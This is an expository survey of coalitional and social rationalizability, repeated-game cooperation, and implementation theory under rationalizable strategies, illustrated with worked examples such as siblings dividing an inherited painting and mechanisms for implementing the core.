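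*Bayesian Coalitional Rationalizability* (Luo and Yang, 2009) proposes an alternative definition. The more recent *Bayesian Coalitional Rationality in Games*, by Luo, Qiao and Yang, defines behaviour as rational for coalitions if no group commonly believes that its members could all gain through a tacit agreement. It proves that common belief in this kind of rationality is always possible in a finite model. *Strongly rational sets for normal-form games*, by Grandjean, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch, studies sets of strategies that contain every strategy a player might rationally choose in any coalition she could belong to, given beliefs that fit the set. Such sets always exist, which again suggests that groups can agree more easily on a range of strategies than on a single combination of them.

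### Public moves from one state to another

In all these games, the players choose once and in secret. Michael Chwe introduced a different setting in 1994, the *social environment*, which consists of a set of outcomes and a list of the moves each coalition can make from one outcome to another. The moves are public, and the players care only about the final outcome.

Herings, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch (2000), in *Social Rationalizability*, apply common knowledge of rationality to this setting. They model each coalition's decision as decisions by its members. After every sequence of past moves, each player decides which possible moves she would join and which she would block, and a coalition can move only if all its members agree. If the players agree to several moves at once, each player has beliefs about which one will take place.

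A player's behaviour is rational if it maximizes her expected payoff at every point it can reach, given beliefs that assign some probability to everything the others might still do. The procedure deletes behaviour that is not rational under any such cautious beliefs, then repeats the test on what remains. It starts with a fixed limit on the number of moves, then lets the limit grow. Herings and his colleagues prove that at least one outcome always survives.

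One of their examples has four outcomes in a row.

| Outcome | Payoffs of players 1, 2 and 3 | Who can move to the next outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 1, 0 | player 1 |
| Second | 2, 0, 0 | player 2 |
| Third | 0, 0, 0 | player 3 |
| Fourth | 0, 1, 0 | nobody |

Player 3 gets 0 whether or not she moves. Player 2 gets 0 by staying at the second outcome and may get 1 if he moves and player 3 then moves on, so he would move. Player 1 foresees this and stays at the start, because moving would bring a payoff of 2 that would soon become 0. The start is the only socially rationalizable outcome. Chwe's own solution, the largest consistent set, was meant to exclude only clearly unreasonable outcomes, but it excludes the start and keeps the other three.

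The method also applies to agreement within a group. Suppose two players who now get 0 can move together to outcomes worth 1, 2 or 3 to each. Blocking the best outcome is never rational, because agreeing to it can only help. A player who agrees to a move that the other blocks loses nothing, unlike a player who hunts stag alone. Once both know that neither will block the best outcome, each agrees to it and blocks the others, because agreeing to a worse one might lead to that one instead.

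Herings and his colleagues also apply their method to a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the players start from mutual cooperation and can publicly switch one at a time. Each wants to defect if only one move is possible, but if two are possible, a player may keep cooperating for fear that the other will defect in turn. They conclude that cooperation can last. This supports cooperation only weakly, because all four outcomes are then rationalizable, including mutual defection.

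Herings, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch (2004) published a version in which a mediator ranks the possible moves and carries out the highest-ranked one that the players accept. *Social Rationalizability with Mediation* (Herings, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch 2021) lets the mediator choose in any way. For example, she might pick the second of three moves, but the first if the third is missing. Two players still always reach the best common outcome. With three players and the same payoffs of 1, 2 and 3, every outcome survives, including staying at 0.

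This happens because a player may have reason to block the outcome that everybody likes best. Suppose she believes that, with probability 7/8, one of the other two players accepts only the outcomes worth 1 and 2, and that, also with probability 7/8, the other accepts only those worth 1 and 3. Otherwise each of them accepts every outcome. She also thinks that the mediator picks the better outcome if the choice is between 1 and 2, and the worst available outcome otherwise. She expects 72/64 if she accepts only 1 and 2, but 71/64 if she also accepts 3, because the mediator would then pick 1 instead of 2 when everyone accepts everything.

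With two players, these beliefs cannot last. After one round, each player knows that the other accepts at least one of the two best outcomes. Accepting both then guarantees at least 2, whereas accepting only 1 and 2 gives at most 2, and nothing if the other accepts only 3. With three players, however, the worst outcome may be the only one that both others accept, even though each also accepts a better one.

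A mediator with a fixed ranking of outcomes restores agreement for any number of players, because adding the best outcome to the list can never make her switch between two worse ones. These results weigh against the view that group rationality follows from individual rationality. Ambrus assumes that groups recognize their common interest. Herings and his colleagues try to derive this from the members' choices, but with three or more people they need an extra assumption about how a mediator settles competing agreements.

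*Rationalizable Behavior in Matching with Externalities* (2026) applies a similar method to people who form couples or other pairs and care about how everyone else is matched. Two people who think of pairing up must therefore predict how the others will respond. The procedure starts with all possible responses. It deletes a response if someone in it would rather be alone, or if two people in it would rather be with each other, whichever of the remaining responses they expect. The paper proves that at least one response always survives by fixing one prediction for each possible pair. This turns the problem into an ordinary matching market, and a stable matching in that market is never deleted. The firms that left a cartel also had to predict whether their former partners would stay together, but there the analyst had to assume the answer.

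### Repeated play

The best-known way to sustain cooperation without a contract is repeated play. In Maor and Solan's Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose the players repeat the game forever and each values a payoff in the next round at a fraction δ of the same payoff now. Under the *grim trigger* strategy, a player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. A player who defects against this strategy gains 1 in that round and loses 2 in every later round. The discounted loss is 2δ/(1 − δ), which is at least 1 when δ is at least 1/3. It is then a Nash equilibrium for both players to use grim trigger.

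Defecting in every round is also an equilibrium, however patient the players are. Grim trigger and constant defection are therefore both rationalizable, and common knowledge of rationality does not ensure cooperation. A player who is choosing between these two strategies, and who expects the other player to use one of them, prefers grim trigger if she thinks the other will play it with a probability of at least (1 − δ)/(2δ). This threshold is 50% if δ is 0.5 and about 6% if δ is 0.9.

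If grim trigger and permanent defection were the only strategies, the repeated game would be a stag hunt, and the pair could support a restriction to grim trigger. With δ at 0.5, each player gets 6 in total if both use grim trigger, while a player whose beliefs favor defection expects at most 3.5. But the repeated game has many more strategies, including cooperating whatever the other player does. That strategy is a best response to grim trigger, so a player cannot rule it out. Permanent defection earns 8 against it, the highest possible payoff, so no coalition can exclude permanent defection. Group reasoning therefore leaves both cooperation and defection possible.

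Maor and Solan study players who do not know how patient the others are. In their model, a player cooperates only if she is patient enough and thinks the other is likely enough to cooperate. For the strategies to form an equilibrium, players who defect must also think the other is likely to defect. Rationalizability does not require this condition, since the players' expectations need not match.

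Other authors keep the equilibrium assumption and let groups deviate in the repeated game. *Coalitions in Repeated Games* (2019) gives an example in which two players always want the same thing. Ordinary equilibria of the repeated game allow every payoff from 0 to 1, because the players may be stuck in a bad equilibrium. In a *perfect coalitional equilibrium*, no group can gain by deviating at any point, so the two players secure a high payoff however impatient they are. This can fail if their interests differ even slightly, because an equilibrium can then include a threat to punish only one of them, which leaves the other no reason to join a deviation. Ali and Liu (2026), in *On Conservative Stable Standard of Behavior and Perfect Coalitional Equilibrium*, prove that the outcomes of perfect coalitional equilibria form the largest set that is stable in a sense proposed by Joseph Greenberg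 in 1989.

Some economists prefer to keep treating a coalition as a single player. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026) defends this choice for agreements that can grow over time. Patient players in a repeated game can usually sustain so many payoffs that the theory predicts little. Treating a coalition as one player gives much sharper predictions, though not always a unique one. It also keeps the calculations manageable, but only for small groups. The number of possible states grows from 52 with four players to 41,106 with six, and the paper's computations cover at most four players.

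## Mechanisms that must work for every rationalizable choice

Unlike Chan, a mechanism designer does not know the preferences of the people she writes rules for. If she also cannot rely on them to predict one another's choices correctly, her rules have to work for every rationalizable choice.

Suppose three siblings, Ada, Ben and Cleo, inherit a painting. Ada values it at 50 euros, Cleo at 10, and Ben at either 40 or 60. The siblings know Ben's value, but the executor of the estate does not. She wants to give the painting to whoever values it most, which is Ada if Ben's value is 40 and Ben if it is 60.

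A *state* is one possible set of preferences, here low or high. A *social choice function* is a social choice rule that assigns exactly one outcome to each state. A mechanism gives each player a list of messages and assigns an outcome to every combination of messages, so it creates a game in every state. The mechanism *fully implements* the function under a given solution concept if, in every state, the game has at least one solution and every solution leads to the function's outcome for that state.

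A mechanism with one good solution can still fail if it also has a bad one. Suppose the executor asks each sibling to report the state, follows the function if all three agree, and otherwise sells the painting for charity. Telling the truth is then a Nash equilibrium. But if Ben's value is high, all three reporting that it is low is also an equilibrium, because Ada wants to keep the painting and neither Ben nor Cleo can get it by reporting something else.

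### Maskin monotonicity

Eric Maskin found a condition that lets a designer break up false agreements of this kind. Xiong (2023), in *Rationalizable implementation of social choice functions*, explains it in terms of a whistle-blower. Suppose everyone reports one state when another is true, and the function selects different outcomes for the two. The function satisfies *Maskin monotonicity* if, in every such case, some player can propose an alternative that is strictly better for her than the reported state's outcome in the true state, but would be no better for her if the report were true. The designer can believe her because she would gain nothing by objecting to a true report.

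The executor's function satisfies the condition because Ben can object whenever everyone misreports his value. If everyone reports low when his value is high, he can offer to buy the painting for 50 euros, which gains him 10 at his true value of 60 but would lose him 10 at 40. If everyone reports high when his value is low, he can offer to give up the painting for 50 euros, which is a good deal at his true value of 40 but would be a bad one at 60.

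Now suppose the executor wants to give the painting to whichever of Ada and Ben values it less. If everyone reports low when Ben's value is high, Ben gets the painting, and nobody has a credible objection, because Ada's and Cleo's preferences are the same in both states and Ben values the painting more than the report implies. He would refuse any swap at a value of 60 that he would refuse at 40.

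No mechanism can fully implement this second function under Nash equilibrium. A mechanism that did would need an equilibrium in the low state that gives Ben the painting. No sibling can gain by deviating from that equilibrium in the low state, and none has a stronger reason to deviate in the high state. The same strategies are therefore an equilibrium in the high state, where the painting should go to Ada.

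Whether a function satisfies the condition also depends on the outcomes the designer can use. If the executor can assign the painting but cannot transfer money, her original function fails too, because every sibling wants the painting in both states.

With three or more players, Maskin monotonicity is also sufficient for Nash implementation if the function chooses an outcome whenever everyone, or everyone but one, likes it best.

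### Existence and exclusion

Kunimoto and Saran (2020), in *Robust Implementation in Rationalizable Strategies in General Mechanisms*, separate the requirement that a solution exist from the requirement that every solution give the right outcome. Dropping the equilibrium assumption makes existence easier, since an infinite game may have rationalizable strategies but no equilibrium. It also makes bad outcomes harder to exclude, since the designer must consider every combination of rationalizable strategies.

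If the players know the state and the designer wants one outcome per state, any mechanism that works under rationalizability also has a Nash equilibrium. It therefore does not help the designer that rationalizable strategies exist under weaker conditions than equilibria do. The argument is simplest with two players. Each player's rationalizable strategy is a best response to some belief about the other's rationalizable strategies. If the mechanism works, all these strategies lead to the same outcome, so all of a player's rationalizable strategies are best responses to that belief. If each player randomizes with the probabilities that the other's belief assigns to her strategies, the two are in a Nash equilibrium.

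Kunimoto and Saran note that, in this setting, designers can implement strictly fewer functions under rationalizability than under Nash equilibrium. For rules that allow several outcomes in a state, the comparison reverses.

Bergemann, Morris and Tercieux (2011) proved in *Rationalizable implementation* that implementation in rationalizable strategies requires *strict Maskin monotonicity*. Under this condition, the whistle-blower's alternative must be strictly worse for her than the function's outcome if the report is true. If a strategy is rationalizable in the reported state because it is a best response to some belief, any other strategy that does equally well against that belief is also rationalizable, so it must lead to the same outcome. The mechanism therefore cannot offer the player a different outcome that she would like equally well in the reported state.

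The two versions of the condition coincide if the designer can charge small sums. When an objection would leave a player exactly as well off in the reported state, a small enough charge makes objecting strictly worse in that state but still better in the true state.

Bergemann and colleagues also proved that the strict condition is sufficient for functions with two properties. A function is *responsive* if it assigns a different outcome to every state, and it satisfies *no worst alternative* if it never gives any player her worst outcome. The executor's function has both, since she can always make a sibling worse off with a fine.

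### Naming the largest number

Their mechanism adapts Maskin's. The executor draws up a finite list of outcomes, in which 50 euros is the only price for the painting. Each sibling reports a state, names a positive whole number, writes an objection to each state the others might report, and chooses a favourite outcome.

- If all three report the same state and name 1, the executor follows the function.
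- If two siblings report the same state and name 1, but the third does something else, the executor looks at the third sibling's objection. If it is credible, she grants it with probability *n*/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the third sibling's number. Otherwise the function's outcome stands and the objector pays a fine of 5 euros.
- In every other case, the sibling with the largest number gets her favourite outcome with probability *n*/(*n* + 1). Otherwise each sibling pays 5 euros and nobody gets the painting.

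Suppose Ben's value is high and he expects the others to report low. If he agrees with them, he gets nothing. If he objects and offers to buy the painting, his expected gain is 2.50 euros if he names 1, 5 euros if he names 2, 8.50 euros if he names 9 and 9.85 euros if he names 99. The gain approaches 10 euros but never reaches it, so he can always do better by naming a higher number. Objecting is better than agreeing, but no objection is a best response.

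The same holds for any sibling who gives some probability to disagreement, because a larger number always makes the fine less likely. A strategy can therefore be a best response only for a sibling who is certain that all three will agree. The first round of deletion removes every number above 1, because choosing one would itself cause a disagreement. It also removes Ben's report of low, because he would object if he were certain that the others would report low. In the second round, Ada and Cleo know that Ben will not report low, so they can no longer be certain of agreement on low and they drop it too. All three report high, and Ben gets the painting.

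This result requires Bernheim's version of rationalizability for infinite games, which Xiong uses. Under Pearce's version, the larger numbers would no longer count after the first round. Ada could then report low in the second round if she expected Cleo to report low too and expected that Ben's written objection would leave the painting with her.

Such number games have attracted criticism since the early 1990s. The mechanism excludes bad outcomes by leaving players who foresee disagreement with no best choice, but real people in that position would still choose something. The executor cannot simply cap the numbers, either. If the highest number allowed were 100 and Cleo won all ties, everyone naming 100 would be a Nash equilibrium, and Cleo would get the painting with probability 100/101.

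The mechanism works even when players have mistaken expectations, but it can fail to give a coalition a definite worth. Suppose Ben truthfully reports high and names 1, while Ada and Cleo act jointly. If they name 9 and 10 and Cleo asks for Ada to have the painting, the pair expects about 44.50 euros instead of nothing. Larger numbers would bring still more, so the pair has no best response and the composite game has no solution.

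### When a player has nothing to lose

Without fines, the no-worst-alternative condition often fails. In Xiong's example with three voters and three possible states, the function always selects the majority winner, the outcome that beats each of the others in a two-way vote. The table lists each voter's ranking from best to worst.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | c, b, a | b, c, a | c, a, b |
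| Voter 2 | a, b, c | a, c, b | c, a, b |
| Voter 3 | a, b, c | b, c, a | b, a, c |
| Majority winner | a | b | c |

A designer can implement this function under Nash equilibrium but not under rationalizability. In state 1, voter 1 gets her worst outcome, so nothing she does can make her worse off and all her strategies are rationalizable. The mechanism must therefore lead to *a* whatever she does, as long as the other two play strategies rationalizable in state 1.

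Suppose the true state is something else, but voter 1 expects the others to behave as they would in state 1. Her own choice then makes no difference, so every strategy of hers is a best response. Voter 2 can reason the same way about state 2, and voter 3 about state 3. Every strategy is therefore rationalizable in every state, so the possible outcomes cannot depend on the state. If the designer could fine the voters, the "no worst alternative" condition would hold and the mechanism with numbers would work.

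Xiong's general condition for responsive functions generalizes this example. A player is *active* in a state if she does not get her worst outcome there, and the designer has to rely on active players. Starting from the full list of states, the designer must be able to eliminate the false ones in some order until only the true one is left. At each step, the whistle-blower must be active in every state still on the list. A separate condition applies when a state has only one active player. That player's report alone settles the outcome, so if it is false, she must have a profitable objection to it whatever the others report.

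Another difficulty arises if several states require the same outcome. Suppose Ben might also value the painting at 30 euros. Ada should have it whether his value is 30 or 40, and at a price of 50 Ben has no reason to object to either report. If the true value is 40, it would be harmless for all three siblings to report 30 or for all three to report 40. But Ada may report 30 because she expects the others to, while they report 40. This mismatch can occur under rationalizability, though not under Nash equilibrium, and it would trigger the executor's rules for disagreement.

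The solution is to treat the two reports as equivalent, so a whistle-blower must be able to object to every report in the group. Bergemann and colleagues used a single objection that works against all of them, whereas Xiong lets the whistle-blower write a separate objection for each. In one of his examples, a player can object with *b* to one report and with *c* to another, but no single outcome or lottery works against both. When there is no worst alternative, allowing separate objections gives a necessary and sufficient condition. Xiong combines it with the condition on active players to characterize all implementable functions for three or more players.

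*An Iterative Approach to Rationalizable Implementation* (Jain, Korpela and Lombardi, 2022) extends the characterization to two players. It also shows how to find the groups of equivalent states without testing every possible grouping. Six states have 203 possible groupings (the paper gives 216), but the procedure needs at most six.

In their two-player example, the function assigns the same outcome to two states and a different one to a third. A mismatch occurs if one player acts as if the state were the first and the other as if it were the second. Under Nash equilibrium, the designer can assign the mismatch an outcome that both players find just as good as the usual one in the first two states, but terrible in the third. This penalty prevents the mismatch from being an equilibrium in the third state. Under rationalizability, Player 1's indifference between the penalty and the usual outcome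 in the first state makes the strategy that leads to the penalty rationalizable there, so the players may end up with the wrong outcome.

### Small doubts about what others know

A designer who expects people to reach an equilibrium may still want a mechanism that works for every rationalizable choice, because small doubts can change what people choose. In the stag hunt, for example, hunting stag yields 3 if both players do it, hunting hare always yields 2, and both choices are rationalizable.

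Now suppose a whole number from 0 to 1,000 is drawn at random, with each equally likely. If it is 0, hunter 1 is injured and can hunt only hare. Hunter 1 learns the number if it is 0, and otherwise learns only which of the pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4}, and so on up to {999, 1,000} contains it. Hunter 2 learns the number if it is 1,000, and otherwise learns only which of the pairs {0, 1}, {2, 3}, and so on up to {998, 999} contains it.

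If hunter 2 learns that the number is 0 or 1, there is an even chance that hunter 1 is injured, so hunter 2 hunts hare. If hunter 1 learns that it is 1 or 2, there is an even chance that hunter 2 has seen "0 or 1" and will hunt hare, so hunter 1 hunts hare too. The same argument applies at each higher number, so hare is now the only rationalizable choice even if the number is 500, when both know that hunter 1 is healthy, both know that both know it, and so on for hundreds of levels.

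Stag becomes the only rationalizable choice under a different doubt. Suppose that at 0 hunter 1 prefers stag whatever hunter 2 does, and that each hunter considers the lower of two possible numbers three times as likely as the higher. The next hunter in the chain is then 75% sure that the other will hunt stag, so the expected payoff is 2.25 from stag and 2 from hare. As before, the same reasoning then applies at each higher number in turn.

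Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz proved the general result in 2007. If players can be uncertain about a wide enough range of payoffs, then any rationalizable strategy, including one that no Nash equilibrium uses, becomes the only rationalizable strategy under some beliefs arbitrarily close to the original ones. As Jain and colleagues explain, Marion Oury and Olivier Tercieux applied this idea to mechanisms in 2012 and found a close link between this kind of robustness and full implementation in rationalizable strategies. A bad outcome that is merely rationalizable in the designer's model may be the only prediction in a situation she cannot distinguish from that model.

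Kunimoto and Saran ask for a mechanism that works whatever the players believe about one another's preferences and beliefs. Any strategy that is rationalizable under one set of beliefs is an equilibrium strategy under another, so the designer has to exclude the same outcomes under either concept. But under Nash equilibrium she also needs an equilibrium to exist for every set of beliefs, which is harder to guarantee than the existence of rationalizable strategies. They find that she can therefore implement strictly more functions under rationalizability, the opposite of the result when players know the state. The advantage disappears if she may use only finite mechanisms, since these always have an equilibrium.

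### Finite mechanisms and correlated equilibrium

Simple finite mechanisms become possible if people have even a slight preference for honesty. Holden, Kartik and Tercieux (2012), in *Simple Mechanisms and Preferences for Honesty*, prove that a designer can then implement any social choice function in two rounds of deleting strictly dominated strategies, if she can punish players suitably.

To allocate the painting, the executor could ask only Ada and Cleo for the state, follow Ada's report, and fine Ada 100 euros if Cleo's report differs. Cleo's report cannot affect what Cleo receives, so a slight preference for honesty is enough to make her tell the truth. Ada knows this, so she tells the truth to avoid the fine. This mechanism works even if the executor wants to give the painting to whichever of Ada and Ben values it less. The argument against that function assumed that the siblings care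 only about the outcome, but now they also care whether their reports are true.

Correlated equilibrium, which is weaker than Nash equilibrium but stronger than rationalizability, offers another way to avoid the race for the largest number. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, but some correlated equilibria are not Nash equilibria. For example, if a mediator tosses a coin and sends both hunters after stag or both after hare, each wants to follow the instruction if the other does, but their choices are not independent, as Nash equilibrium requires. Every strategy in a correlated equilibrium is rationalizable (with correlated beliefs), because it is a best response to a belief about the other strategies in the same equilibrium. Some rationalizable strategies, such as the corner strategies in Bernheim's game, belong to no correlated equilibrium.

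Banerjee, Chen and Sun (2025), in *Correlated equilibrium implementation*, prove that a social choice function is implementable in correlated equilibria if and only if it satisfies Maskin monotonicity. Their mechanism is finite. They assume that the players know the state and that the designer can impose fines, though nobody pays any in equilibrium.

In the painting example, each sibling would report the state twice, so each has only four possible messages. The executor uses one report as a claim about the state and the other to learn the sibling's own value. She randomly picks one sibling's claim and who checks it. If Ben's value is high and Ada claims that it is low, Ben's report of his own value counts as an objection. He can then usually buy the painting for 50 euros, and Ada pays a fine larger than anything she could gain from the false claim.

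Ben has a reason to report his own value truthfully because, after an objection, there is a small chance that the executor will use the reported values to choose among options designed to reward truthful reports. Additional fines deter him from making a false claim that only he would challenge.

One step of the proof requires players to have correct expectations. A player has a strict incentive to reveal her preferences if she thinks someone may make a false claim. In a correlated equilibrium, any player who could expose a false claim assigns it positive probability whenever it may occur. Under rationalizability, she might be certain that nobody will make one, and then she may not care what she reports about herself. The manuscript's proof for functions also refers to a message that is not in its mechanism. The reference is apparently left over from the version for rules that allow several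 outcomes.

Banerjee and colleagues chose correlated equilibrium because people can reach it without strategic reasoning. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell showed in 2000 that it emerges from *regret matching*, in which players tend to switch to strategies that would have served them better in the past. Over time, the frequencies of the players' strategy combinations approach the set of correlated equilibria. In Bernheim's game, regret matching therefore leads to the Nash equilibrium, whereas responding to the other player's last choice may not.

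If every correlated equilibrium of a mechanism gives the right outcome, players who follow regret matching will eventually produce that outcome almost all the time, even if they know nothing about one another's preferences. In a simulation of trade between a buyer and a seller, the players did so. This helps a designer whose mechanism people will use repeatedly, but not an executor who divides an estate once.

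## Mechanisms for the core

The executor in the last section wanted one outcome in each state, but the core usually contains many. In the example of the seller who values an object at 40 euros and the two buyers who value it at 100 and 80, the first buyer gets the object in every core outcome, and the price can be anything from 80 to 100. Below 80, the seller and the second buyer would do better by trading with each other, and above 100 the first buyer would rather not buy. A mechanism for this core has to make every price in that range possible and exclude all other outcomes.

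### The Nash program

In 1953 John Nash proposed modeling the steps of a negotiation as moves in a non-cooperative game and checking whether the game's equilibria give the cooperative solution. *Fifty Years of the Nash Program, 1953-2003* (Serrano, 2004) surveys the research that followed.

Nash's example was a demand game. Suppose two players are worth nothing apart and 4 together, so the core contains every division of the 4. Each player names an amount without seeing the other's. If the amounts add up to 4 or less, each player gets the amount they named. Otherwise, both get nothing.

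Any two demands that add up to 4 form a Nash equilibrium, so the equilibria cover the whole core. But both players demanding 4 is also an equilibrium, since neither can gain by asking for less. Nash therefore added a little uncertainty about the total. As this uncertainty vanishes, the equilibrium demands approach 2 each if the players care only about money.

The demand game works less well under rationalizability than under Nash equilibrium. A player who is sure that the other will ask for 1 asks for 3. If both players think this way, both ask for 3 and get nothing, although each acted rationally.

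### A broker who names the prices

Serrano (1995), in *A Market to Implement the Core*, found rules that lead to the core in any convex game, where a player never adds less by joining a larger coalition. Platt (2008), in *Spoilers, Blocking Coalitions, and the Core*, describes the steps:

1. Chance selects one player as the broker, who names a price for each of the other players.
2. The others respond in a fixed order. Each either accepts her price or declines and proposes to buy a group of the others at the prices already named.
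3. The rules then check the proposals in the same order. A proposal succeeds if everyone in the group accepted their price and no earlier buyer has taken any of them.
4. A successful buyer gets her new coalition's worth minus the prices she pays. The broker does the same with the players left over, and a buyer whose proposal fails is on her own.

Suppose each of three players is worth nothing alone, any pair is worth 2, and all three together are worth 6. The core then contains every division of the 6 that gives each player between 0 and 4. Player 1 is the broker and player 2 responds first.

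If the broker offers the others 0.5 each, hoping to keep 5, player 2 declines and offers player 3 the same 0.5. Player 3 accepts because she cannot buy player 2, who has not accepted a price. Player 2 keeps 1.5 of the pair's worth of 2, and the broker gets nothing. To keep both players, the broker has to offer them at least 2 in total. If he offers exactly 2, he keeps 4, the most that anyone gets in the core.

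Each broker therefore reaches only the core divisions that are best for him. The other core divisions arise as averages over the random choice of broker. If each player is equally likely to be the broker and always offers the others 1 each, everyone gets 2 on average. Platt notes that some core divisions require particular probabilities of each player being chosen as broker.

The result relies on *subgame perfect equilibrium*, a Nash equilibrium in which the players' plans would still be an equilibrium from every later point in the game. Without this requirement, players 2 and 3 could threaten to buy nobody and to refuse every proposal except one that gives player 2 a price of 5 and player 3 a price of 0.5. The broker would then name those prices, because keeping 0.5 is better than getting nothing. This is a Nash equilibrium, but its outcome is outside the core, since players 1 and 3 get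 1 in total although they are worth 2 as a pair. Subgame perfection rules it out because player 3 would not carry out the threat if the broker offered her 1, as refusing would leave her with nothing.

Common knowledge of rationality, applied to plans made in advance, does not rule out the threat either, because every Nash equilibrium strategy is rationalizable. However, if everyone also expects the others to be rational at every later point, the players do not need to coordinate on an equilibrium. The last player to respond compares two known amounts, the player before her predicts that choice, and the broker predicts both responses. This reasoning leaves only ties unresolved. At prices of 1 each, players 2 and 3 gain nothing by declining, so Serrano assumes that an indifferent player accepts. Without that assumption, the broker could offer each of them a cent more.

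### Outsiders who interfere

Platt shows that the players a coalition would leave behind can prevent it from leaving. The usual justification for the core, that a coalition leaves whenever it can do better, omits these players. In his example, players 1 and 2 can get up to 2 each as a pair, as can players 1 and 3, while players 2 and 3 can get up to 3 each. All three together can divide 6, with at most 4 for any player. The current division gives players 1, 2 and 3 payoffs of 1, 4 and 1.

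Players 1 and 3 would both gain by leaving together. But under rules that Roger Lagunoff published in 1994, each player publicly proposes one coalition in turn. If player 1 proposes leaving with player 3, player 2 offers player 3 a partnership worth 3 to each of them. Player 3 accepts, and player 1 gets nothing. Player 1 foresees this and proposes no change, so player 2 keeps 4. The division survives although it is not in the core, which contradicts Lagunoff's theorem.

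Other mechanisms keep outsiders from making such conditional offers. In *Non-cooperative implementation of the core* (Serrano and Vohra, 1997), the players first propose a status quo, and one of them may then propose a new coalition. Only that coalition's members can respond, so an outsider cannot lure any of them away. *Signaling, Screening, and Core Stability* (Kamishiro, Vohra and Serrano, 2022) extends these rules to players with private information.

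In Perry and Reny's (1994) *A Noncooperative View of Coalition Formation and the Core*, any player can interrupt with a new proposal, which replaces the one on the table. A proposal becomes binding once all members of the coalition accept it. Negotiation runs in continuous time, so players can always reject a proposal outside the core before it takes effect. To exclude spoilers, Perry and Reny need strategies to be *stationary*, meaning that players react to a proposal in the same way whatever happened earlier. Player 2 could then no longer make his offer only after player 1 had proposed the pair. If player 3 would accept the offer at that point, she would also want to make it herself beforehand.

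### Rules that do not depend on preferences

In the demand game, the players name payoffs. Bergin and Duggan object to these rules in *An Implementation-theoretic Approach to Non-cooperative Foundations*. The payoffs a coalition can obtain depend on its members' preferences, so the rules change whenever the preferences do. A constitution or a company charter does not change in this way, and a designer who does not know the preferences could not write such rules.

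They also show that the task is trivial without this restriction when there are at least three players. Each player names a list of payoffs from the core. If all the players, or all but one, name the same list, that list takes effect. Otherwise, a fixed list from the core does. Everyone naming the same list is an equilibrium, because no single player can change the result. Since the rules allow only payoffs from the core, both the equilibria and the rationalizable strategies give exactly the core. The same game works for any other cooperative solution, so it explains nothing about the core.

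Bergin and Duggan therefore look for one set of rules that leads to the core whatever the players' preferences are. The rules must be stated in terms of physical outcomes, such as who gets the object and who pays what. They give such rules for two versions of the core, based on Aumann and Peleg's two definitions of what a coalition can guarantee itself. The two sets of rules differ in when outsiders can punish a coalition that leaves.

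When physical outcomes are fixed, the core is a social choice rule that selects a set of outcomes in each state. It satisfies Maskin monotonicity, the main condition for Nash implementation. Suppose an outcome is in the core in one state, and the state then changes so that nobody prefers any alternative to that outcome unless they already did before. If a coalition could improve on the outcome in the new state, all its members would prefer what they can obtain by leaving. They would all have preferred it in the old state too, so the coalition could have improved on the outcome then, which contradicts the outcome being in the core.

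If the second buyer's value rises from 80 to 90 in the market for the object, a price of 85 drops out of the core. She can expose a false report that her value is still 80 by offering to buy the object at 87. She gains 3 if her value is 90 and would lose 7 if it were 80.

The proof assumes that leaving gives a coalition access to the same physical outcomes in both states. This is true if its members trade only what they own. It may be false for a cartel under the γ-core, because the remaining firms' equilibrium outputs depend on their costs.

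Platt adds that the core meets the other condition for Nash implementation, which concerns outcomes that all players but one like best. With three or more traders who each want more money for themselves, no two share a favourite outcome, so the condition holds trivially. An abstract mechanism can therefore implement the core under Nash equilibrium, and researchers in the Nash program look for more natural mechanisms.

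### Sets of outcomes without correct expectations

In *Rationalizable Implementation of Correspondences*, Kunimoto and Serrano study what changes when a designer wants to implement a set of outcomes and assumes only common knowledge of rationality. By their definition, a mechanism implements a rule if, in every state, the outcomes of all combinations of rationalizable strategies are exactly those the rule selects.

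Their main condition is *uniform monotonicity*. Let *F*(*s*) be the set of outcomes that the rule selects in state *s*. Suppose that, for every outcome *a* in *F*(*s*) and every player, any outcome she likes no better than *a* in state *s* is also one she likes no better than *a* in state *t*. The condition then requires every outcome in *F*(*s*) to be in *F*(*t*).

Maskin's condition applies to each outcome separately. An outcome may drop out of the set only if some player has come to prefer an alternative to that outcome. Under uniform monotonicity, it may drop out if some player has come to prefer an alternative to at least one outcome in the set.

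Every rule that satisfies Maskin's condition also satisfies the uniform one. If no player's preference reverses against any outcome in *F*(*s*) when the state changes from *s* to *t*, Maskin's condition requires each of these outcomes to be in *F*(*t*), as the uniform condition does. The two conditions are equivalent for a rule that selects a single outcome in each state.

Kunimoto and Serrano prove that uniform monotonicity is necessary. Suppose no preference reverses against any outcome in *F*(*s*) between state *s* and state *t*. A strategy that is rationalizable in state *s* is a best response to some belief under which only outcomes in *F*(*s*) occur. If the player is certain of what the others will do, no alternative is better in state *s*, so none is better in state *t*, and the strategy is still a best response. All the strategies that are rationalizable in state *s* therefore remain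 rationalizable in state *t*, and so do their outcomes.

Their proof treats uncertain beliefs in the same way, by comparing outcomes one case at a time. This step is not valid as it stands, because a best response to an uncertain belief may do badly in some of the cases. The result still holds when there are finitely many outcomes. For each outcome *a* in the set, there is then a number *c* such that a switch from *a* to another outcome is worth at most *c* times as much to the player in state *t* as it was in state *s*. If she divides the probability of each case by its *c* and rescales, the strategy is a best response to the new belief in state *t*. (If some *c* is zero, nothing beats that outcome in state *t*, and she can simply be certain of that case.)

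### A rule that only rationalizable play can implement

Kunimoto and Serrano give a family of rules for two players that satisfy the uniform condition but not Maskin's. The smallest has four outcomes. Player 1's payoffs are the same in both states, while player 2 likes B in state 1 and dislikes it in state 2.

| Outcome | Player 1 | Player 2, state 1 | Player 2, state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 1 |
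| B | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The rule accepts all four outcomes in state 1 but only D in state 2. No mechanism can implement it under Nash equilibrium, because an equilibrium that leads to A in state 1 would still be an equilibrium in state 2, where the only change is that B is worse for player 2.

The mechanism below implements the rule in rationalizable strategies. Player 1 picks a row and player 2 a column.

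| | c1 | c2 | c3 | c4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | A | A | B | C |
| r2 | B | A | A | C |
| r3 | A | B | A | C |
| r4 | C | C | C | D |

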